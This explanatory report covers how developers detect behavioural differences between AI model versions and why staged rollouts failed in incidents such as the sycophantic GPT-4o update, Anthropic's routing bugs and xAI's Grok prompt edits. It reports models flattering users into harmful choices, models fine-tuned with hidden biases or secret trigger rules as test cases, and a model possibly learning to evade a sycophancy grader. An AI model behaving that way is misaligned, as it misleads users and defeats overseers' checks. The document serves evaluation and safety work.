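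When a provider announces an update, the firm can test the new version before switching. An unannounced update is already serving customers by the time the firm can test it, so testing can only limit the damage. The firm could run one of the cheap detection tests every hour, run the full set of contract tests if that test flags a change, and send traffic to a fallback if the contract tests fail. The fallback must be ready in advance, and could be a dated version that the provider promises not to alter or a model from another company. A firm without a fallback can rewrite its prompts or suspend the feature.

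The evidence for these gates is still limited. Chishti and colleagues manually ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Results varied most between versions on tasks that required structured output, while database and login code stayed fairly stable. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They take this as a possible sign of an unannounced change, but with so few runs it could also have been chance.

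They acknowledge setting their thresholds by intuition. A 100% requirement is especially hard to verify, because 20 successes in 20 runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

### Describing differences from paired answers

Once developers know that two versions differ, they can use model diffing to find out how, without starting from a list of expected differences. Anthropic compares it to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia with a change tracker, so that the editor reads only the new entries.

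*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two diffing methods that use only the models' answers. Both models were given the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the candidate uses more tables."

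The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept or pattern. A separate "reader" model, fitted with such an autoencoder, processes the answers from both versions. Features that are active much more often for one version's answers become hypotheses about how the versions differ. The method requires access to the reader's internal activity, but not to that of the two versions.

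The researchers tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using a language model as judge. They measured frequency, the share of answer pairs in which the behavior appeared, and accuracy, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it. One hypothesis was that a Qwen model, which other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, gave harmful advice. This behavior appeared in only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%), but the hypothesis was 100% accurate. A serious fault can therefore reliably distinguish two models even when it is uncommon.

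The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting language models rated their hypotheses, but they described the same change differently. Between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported more tables, whereas the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw them. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. For the Qwen model, only the language-model method detected that answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. It is also the simpler method, so a developer would probably do best to start with it.

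Both methods failed a harder test, on a Gemma model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman but not to state this. Both correctly found that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and worse answers, but neither found the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later established that the model never stated the assumption in their data, and that few of the prompts called for it to do so.

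### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts will miss behavior that none of them triggers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built a diffing agent, a language model that compares two models using prompts it chooses itself. The agent gets a starting prompt and ten turns, and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, look for a difference, try to disprove any difference it finds using new prompts, and report nothing if the evidence is weak. The team ran the agent 50 times per pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

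The agents found specific differences between Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused a request about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. In stories about brave workers, Gemini 3 Flash made every hero male and named many of them Elias Thorne, while its predecessor varied both sex and name. The team reports that its findings held up in spot checks.

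It also tested the agent on cases with known answers. When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference. In another test, one model received a secret instruction whenever a prompt met some condition, for example to reply in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent often found all or part of the rule, but it identified the behavior better than the condition. In this example, it reported that the model used French for English prompts of fewer than about 175 characters, which is close to 30 words.

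Comparison helped most with subtle changes. When the team made a model's answers about 10% longer or changed how it indented code, agents that could compare two models almost always did better than agents that saw only the changed one. An agent that sees only the changed model cannot know that its answers used to be shorter.

The agent failed on the same Gemma model as the other methods. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote short, unformatted answers and, in conversations about safety, no longer said it was an AI before offering help. Several of these findings held up when the team checked them, but the agent did not find the intended change, an assumption about the user's sex. The team attributes this failure to the test model, which fine-tuning had also damaged in more obvious ways.

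That is a fair defense of the agent, which did find real differences. It is less reassuring for a release, because a real candidate also has side effects, and a dangerous change could be harder to notice than they are. The agent is more likely to miss such a change because each run stops once it has confirmed one difference, and many runs may stop at the most obvious one. A developer could give later runs a list of the differences already found and tell them to look for others.

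### Looking inside the models

A developer also has the weights of both its versions, so it can use white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings. Black-box methods see only its inputs and outputs. The best-known white-box tool for diffing is the crosscoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one set of features from the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. For each feature i it learns a direction in model A, dᵢᴬ, and one in model B, dᵢᴮ. The relative length of the two shows which model uses the feature:

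R = |dᵢᴬ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

A value near 1 means that the feature belongs almost entirely to A, near 0 to B, and near 0.5 to both.

Training pushes a crosscoder toward shared features because they help it reconstruct both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) countered this by reserving some features for each model, so that a feature reserved for one isn't used to reconstruct the other. In tests on artificial data, this version found more of the real differences but usually produced more false positives.

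They then compared models from different developers. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1. To confirm what a feature does, they strengthened or weakened it while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Weakening the Qwen feature made the model more truthful about Tiananmen Square.

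The researchers had expected political features like these from earlier work, but they were surprised to find a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model would not give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This feature is better evidence than the political ones that crosscoders can find differences nobody was looking for.

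Results were less consistent when training was repeated. In five runs with different settings or random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times, but more specific features about topics such as Taiwan appeared only two or three times. Failing to find a difference in one run is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that their method could work poorly when comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. This matters for side-by-side deployment because the candidate is often a fine-tuned version of the model it runs beside. An earlier article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related problem, in which features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret. It proposes reserving some features for what the models share, which makes the exclusive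 ones easier to interpret.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use a simpler signal that suits fine-tuned models. They run both models on ordinary web text and subtract the baseline's score for each possible next token from the candidate's. They then identify the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in unrelated text. The method needs no internal activity beyond these scores, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

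The method gave an investigating agent more useful clues than an earlier method based on internal activity, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. In models that researchers had trained to have hidden biases, it identified more than a third of the biases without prompts aimed at them. It could provide leads that a search of ordinary answers would not, but it would still miss most of the biases.

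### Deciding which differences matter

All these methods find many differences that are real but harmless. Somebody has to pick out the ones that matter, and which ones matter depends on the product as well as the model. For example, one of the Gemini models ended every answer with an extra line break, even when told not to. A person reading a chat wouldn't notice, but a program that expects an exact string could fail.

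Language models can shorten the list of findings. Kempf and colleagues had three of them rate how interesting each hypothesis was, and Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings for each pair of models. But a finding can be interesting without being dangerous. For example, Gemini chose the finding that two models preferred different methods of calculating Fibonacci numbers. A developer would do better to have a model sort findings by possible harm and have people read everything in the serious categories.

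Black-box findings are easier to judge because they describe behavior that has already occurred and come with example answers. A product manager can read that a model has stopped saying it is an AI and decide whether that is acceptable, and the developer can measure how often it happens. But black-box methods can't find faults that the prompts don't trigger, and Kempf and colleagues say their methods have not been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

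White-box methods may find a tendency before it shows in any answer. Kempf and colleagues think access to the Gemma model's internal activity could plausibly have revealed its assumption about users. However, a feature or a list of tokens does not show what the model will do or how often. Most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that fine-tuning can change how a model represents a concept it already had, and the software then wrongly labels that concept as new.

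Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that false alarms are acceptable because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, but this holds only if someone has time to check. They had thousands of candidate features, so they first kept those whose automatically written descriptions sounded concerning, then tested these by steering. This filter saves work, but it brings back some of the weakness that diffing is meant to avoid, because someone must decide in advance what sounds concerning. It would discard a strange habit that looks innocent, even though such habits can point to a fault in training, as OpenAI's search for the source of its models' goblin metaphors showed.

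A developer with access to both models can benefit from using the two kinds of method in sequence. White-box results can suggest behaviors to look for, and a diffing agent can then write prompts to see whether they appear. If one does and people judge it harmful, the developer can write a grader for it and measure how often it occurs in a shadow test or canary. These measurements should use new conversations, because such a wide search will have produced some false alarms.

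## When users prefer the worse version

In an A/B test of a chatbot, users make much of the decision about which version is better. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers they pick when they see both side by side, and how they use the product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April 2025 an important measure was how many people came back each day or week.

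These are all measures of approval. A thumbs-up for bad advice looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for good advice, and a person may return every day to a chatbot that is harming them.

Developers can therefore separate success metrics, which a change is supposed to improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the change succeeds otherwise. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a new version of o4-mini, meant to improve the length of its answers, within a week of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company did so because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The monitoring worked as a guardrail in this case, but OpenAI had no such guardrail for flattery six weeks earlier.

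### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. In particular, the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with the other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

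OpenAI also tested the combined model. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers had made many candidates and gave a handful to users. Users preferred the one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Picking the best-liked of several candidates can favor flattery even if nobody trained the models to flatter.

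The doubts came from OpenAI's own testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says some of them felt the model was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post suggests. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI launched the model because of its good results with users.

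The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained at once. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and it began the rollback the next day.

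The rollback restored a version from late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The baseline therefore had some of the same fault, which could not be found by comparing the two versions.

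### How approval can rise along with harm

Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations with each of two versions. In a few of them, the model validates something harmful, such as a plan to stop taking medication, and most of those users are pleased.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 99,500 | 98,500 |
| Approval in ordinary conversations | 80% | 82% |
| Conversations with harmful validation | 500 | 1,500 |
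| Approval in those conversations | 90% | 90% |
| Overall approval | 80.1% | 82.1% |

The candidate's overall approval is two points higher, while harmful validation triples. Most of the gain comes from ordinary conversations, but the extra harmful validation would have raised overall approval by 0.1 points even if approval in ordinary conversations had stayed at 80%.

Even if users gave a thumbs-down in every conversation with harmful validation, the candidate would still lead by 80.8% to 79.6%, because these conversations are too rare to move the average much. When the affected users approve of the harmful answers, complaints also become a poor place to find them. In the table's example, only 150 of the candidate's 17,880 thumbs-down conversations (0.8%) involve harmful validation, compared with 1.5% of a random sample.

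Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort a person's beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the person handed moral judgments to the model and those in which they handed it important personal decisions. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. People seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm. But the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

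### Experiments with flattering models

Controlled experiments can provide that comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

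Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more willing to use the model again in the two experiments for which the researchers give a percentage. But flattery made people 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who ran an A/B test based on ratings and return visits would probably have chosen the flattering model.

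However, these experiments had no neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. The results may therefore show a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, then choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often cited objective advice.

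Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a limit to this preference. They compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three personas they created from it using system prompts: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60% and the strongly sycophantic persona 9%.

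In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective persona and 4.41 with the ordinary model, and average trust was 3.73 and 4.26. But neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage. The prompts changed the personas' tone as well as how much they agreed with users, so a warmer objective persona might have done better.

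If this result holds more widely, a more flattering model may not always beat the baseline in an A/B test. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. The more common danger may be that an A/B test leads developers to reject a candidate that fixes existing flattery, because users prefer the flattering baseline.

OpenAI met resistance when it replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, which some users found cold. Fortune (2026) reports more protests when the company prepared to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, so the protests are better evidence of how strongly some users felt than of what most preferred.

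### Whether the safeguards worked in April 2025

To OpenAI's credit, it recognized the problem within two days of completing the rollout and began returning users to the old version a day later. Problems with a model's tone can be hard to identify before real people use it. The AI newsletter Interconnects called the company's review "fairly extensive", with hundreds of signals to check. It also noted that odd models are common in development, so relying on a qualitative judgment feels risky.

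Critics reply that OpenAI had the warning it needed. On the day OpenAI published its longer account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, puts more weight on missing measurements. He writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that the model was violating its own goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

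The rollback worked, but the small trial before release gave no protection because its results supported release. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the full rollout took two days. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but with the same metrics it would probably have ended in the same release.

The public noticed this fault because it was so obvious, but people are much less reliable at detecting milder flattery. Altman had received strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but the March version stayed in service after the rollback. Some users also welcome validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the user discussions it examined, while other users described ChatGPT's support as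 a form of therapy.

It is harder to say how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI has not said how often testers dislike a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens with every update, giving them a veto would block almost every release. Still, their doubts deserved more weight than usual here because those doubts did not depend on user approval, which had already influenced both the model's training and its selection.

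A sensible rule would be to measure whatever a tester objects to. The developer would ask what feels wrong, write a grader for it, and run the grader on answers already collected in the A/B test. This might delay a release by a few days. OpenAI has promised to go further and block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when the A/B test looks good.

### Guardrails against flattery and their costs

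The most direct guardrail is to have a language model score a random sample of answers from both arms of the A/B test for sycophancy. If the grader is accurate, detecting the table's example rise in harmful validation from 0.5% to 1.5% would take about 1,550 independent conversations per version, by the same calculation as for other harms. Rarer harms require larger samples. *Who's in Charge?* found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of a random sample of Claude conversations. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 31,000 conversations per version, which is still a small number for a large service.

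Developers should also break results down by topic. In the same sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. A large increase in the first rate could look minor in the overall average.

A developer who chooses the wrong measure of sycophancy could miss the problem. One of Naveed and Fain's tests checks whether a model's feedback on a piece of work becomes more positive when the user claims to like it. This happened in 95% of comparisons with the ordinary model and 90% with the strongly sycophantic persona, so the test would have ranked the ordinary model as more sycophantic. Another test describes the same quarrel from each person's side. The ordinary model told both people that they were not at fault in 25% of cases,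 and the strongly sycophantic persona did so in 63%. A developer needs several such tests, but they are cheap to run and don't expose users to the model. Soon after the GPT-4o rollback, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* cited one by an outside developer, Tim Duffy.

A developer could also ask users about flattery directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than restrained ones, a very large difference. Two versions of a real product would usually differ much less in sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". A survey could therefore support a grader but should not replace it.

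A guardrail also loses value if the developer trains on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The A/B results are more convincing because they come from real conversations. But a model trained this way may learn to flatter in ways the grader misses, a worry *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises about the GPT-5 results. So at least one measure of sycophancy should stay out of training.

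### What OpenAI promised and what it did

Those A/B measurements are good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It has also published comparisons between versions of the same product. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

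OpenAI had also promised to announce even subtle updates, which it has largely done, and to explain their known limitations. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that the April 2025 update lacked a detailed changelog, but by March 2026 OpenAI's notes covered changes as small as cutting back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". The notes still seldom list limitations, and they included an accidental cut to one model's thinking time only when the company reversed it, more than three weeks later.

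Other promises are harder to check. The notes up to May 2026 do not mention the opt-in "alpha" tests that OpenAI said it might run before some launches. If the company has blocked a launch because of a model's personality, outsiders might not know.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback, and promised a choice of personalities, which users now have. But in October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

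## Incidents in which staged rollout failed or was skipped

OpenAI gave its flattering version of GPT-4o to a group of users before the full release, and their reactions supported the release. Other companies have used rollout stages that could not have revealed the fault in a change, or have released a change to everyone at once. Many of the best-documented cases come from conventional software.

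### Faults lost in the noise

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a routing error on August 5, 2025 began sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. In effect, Anthropic was running a canary of the new servers without knowing it, so nobody was comparing the results with a control group.

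The routing was also sticky, so the fault affected some users more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the episode had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some had many. The fault affected fewer than four in a million requests made to the same model through Google Cloud.

Two more faults appeared in late August. A configuration error on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in an answer, so an English reply might contain a Thai greeting. The other fault was in the code that picks out the most probable next tokens, for which Anthropic used a fast, approximate method. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround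 had also masked a deeper fault in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong tokens for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases it first to a small canary group. It says these checks failed mainly because it relied on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations missed the problems users were complaining about. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load balancing change.

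Sending a small share of requests to the wrong servers can have an effect on the average that is hard to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the right servers succeed at a task 80% of the time and the wrong ones 60% of the time. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls to 79.84%. With the same power and significance level as in the earlier calculations, a developer would need about 980,000 scored answers from before the fault and as many from after it began to detect the drop. If the share reaches 16%, about 2,600 from each period are enough. But a developer who sorts the answers by the type of server that produced them needs only about 80 from each type.

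That is a good argument for one of Anthropic's remedies, running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, provided that the results record which server answered. The company also wrote more sensitive evaluations and added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process. In a Hacker News comment quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn objected that Anthropic was relying even more on evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code returns the right result. His objection is strong for the token-picking fault, because finding the largest numbers in a list has one correct answer. A program can therefore check the fast method against a slow, exact one without judging the quality of any text, though the test would have had to include the batch sizes that triggered the fault. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and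 accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Users were the first to notice the decline in Claude's quality. By late August, people were speculating that Anthropic was throttling its models or had secretly changed them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Engineers deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4, 30 days after it began, and the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

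### Testing a different build from the one users have

Six months later, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that its staff could not reproduce. A change on March 26, 2026 was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude kept working but could no longer see why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing stored text, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

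The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and a period of use by employees. But some employees were using a build meant for trying out new features, and two unrelated changes made the bug harder to find. One was an internal-only experiment with message queues. The other altered how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10, after 15 days.

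Companies that run many experiments at once should expect employees to test configurations that differ from the ones customers have. Ten independent experiments that can each be on or off produce 1,024 possible configurations, and an employee who tries the product sees one of them. A randomized A/B test works fairly well despite this because both groups contain a similar mix of the other experiments, but employee testing lacks that protection. If an internal experiment covers the whole staff, no employee has the configuration that customers have.

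Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. It also tested whether an automatic review could have caught the bug by giving the faulty code to two models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. One success on a bug the testers already knew about is weak evidence that such reviews work, though they are cheap to run and don't expose users to the code.

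More realistic testing by staff would have helped less with the other two Claude Code changes that spring. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown the drawback of lowering the default reasoning effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the decision after 34 days. An A/B test with a good measure of finished work might have settled the matter sooner.

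Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt on the same day it released Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the new model. Engineers later linked the limit to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

### Changes that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It released each new version of the program, called the sensor, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the sensor relies on small files that describe new patterns of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released these files separately from the sensor and did not put them through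 the same stages. Customers could not delay the files, even if they stayed on an older version of the sensor.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released an update file for its security sensor that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not fix those that had crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

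CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that was almost five months old. The definition for this type of file listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The test files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read it. The same was true of the first four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released to customers, and the company took their success as a reason to trust the next ones. On July 19, a file required a particular value in that field for the first time, and the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A canary release to a few hundred computers would almost certainly have caught this. CrowdStrike now releases such files to successively larger groups, waits after each step, and lets customers control when they receive them.

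CrowdStrike used the fast route because attackers change their methods quickly. Cloudflare (2025) gives the same reason for sending one file to its whole network every few minutes. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The file lists the request features that the model uses. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software used about 60 features and had a fixed limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed. Much of the traffic on Cloudflare's network failed for about three hours.

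Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, a program rebuilt the file by querying the database. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated, and a good file otherwise. Each file then went to the entire network, which failed, recovered and failed again. An automated test detected errors three minutes after they began, but engineers first suspected an attack and needed about two hours to become confident that the file was responsible. The gradual database change did not work as a canary because all the machines received the same file, so there was never an unaffected group to compare with an affected one.

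Returning to older software would not have solved the problem. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-routing software to a new one, and both used the bad file. The new version returned errors, while the old version ran without errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set their sites to block bots would have turned away real visitors. A chatbot that starts giving worse advice would also fail without raising the error rate.

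Speed does matter during an attack, and Cisco makes a similar exception for its hand-written filter patterns. But a very short canary would have added little delay, and the five minutes of data that Google requires for its own canaries would probably have been enough to catch either crash. Cloudflare's first list of remedies included stricter checks on its own files and more switches for turning off a feature everywhere, but not a gradual release of the files.

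### Prompt changes at xAI

A change to a chatbot's prompt can easily skip the usual rollout stages because it requires no training. xAI, the company behind Grok, had two such incidents in 2025. In one, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers people on the social network X, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The account began to make false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions. Users of X noticed, and Grok seemed normal again the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised further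 checks and began to publish Grok's prompts.

Over the July 4 holiday weekend, xAI added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other code that feeds Grok's account restored a set of discarded instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account.

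xAI blamed the code update, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and said that it had removed the old instructions and rebuilt the system around them. It may be right, but outsiders have no comparison that would separate the effect of this update from that of the new line in the prompt. A canary for each change, a few days apart, would have provided one. The July incident also exposed a limit of the remedy from May. People who read a published prompt can't see instructions that another piece of code adds to it, so reviewers need to check the full text that reaches the model.

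### Code that nobody used during its rollout

Google had released in stages the code that brought down much of its cloud service on June 12, 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), posted by Ventrata, a firm whose checkout system the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's full report. On May 29, engineers had added a new check to the program that decides whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and is within its quota. They released the code region by region without any problem, but the new code ran only when the program encountered a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet.

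In May 2025, Google Cloud added new quota-checking code to Service Control, the program that authorizes its API requests, and rolled it out region by region. The rollout never ran the part of the code that later failed, because no existing policy triggered it. Two weeks later, someone added a policy that did, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

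Google engineers were working on the outage within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had built in a switch for turning off the new check, and used it to disable the check everywhere within 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page depended on the same infrastructure, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

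Google says a feature flag would have caught the fault before it reached customers. Feature flags let engineers turn on a new feature for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. This would have worked only if those first projects also had a policy that triggered the check. Google also promised to spread policy data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, which addresses the failure more directly.

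A canary for a language model can also pass without testing what changed. Suppose a candidate version has a new tool that one conversation in 10,000 calls for. A canary of 5,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of never using the tool, in which case it will pass however badly the tool works. An operator can guard against this by counting how often the canary uses whatever has changed and holding the release until the count is large enough.

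### Old and new versions running together by accident

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after an incomplete rollout. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had written new code for its order-routing program so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting that day. The code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

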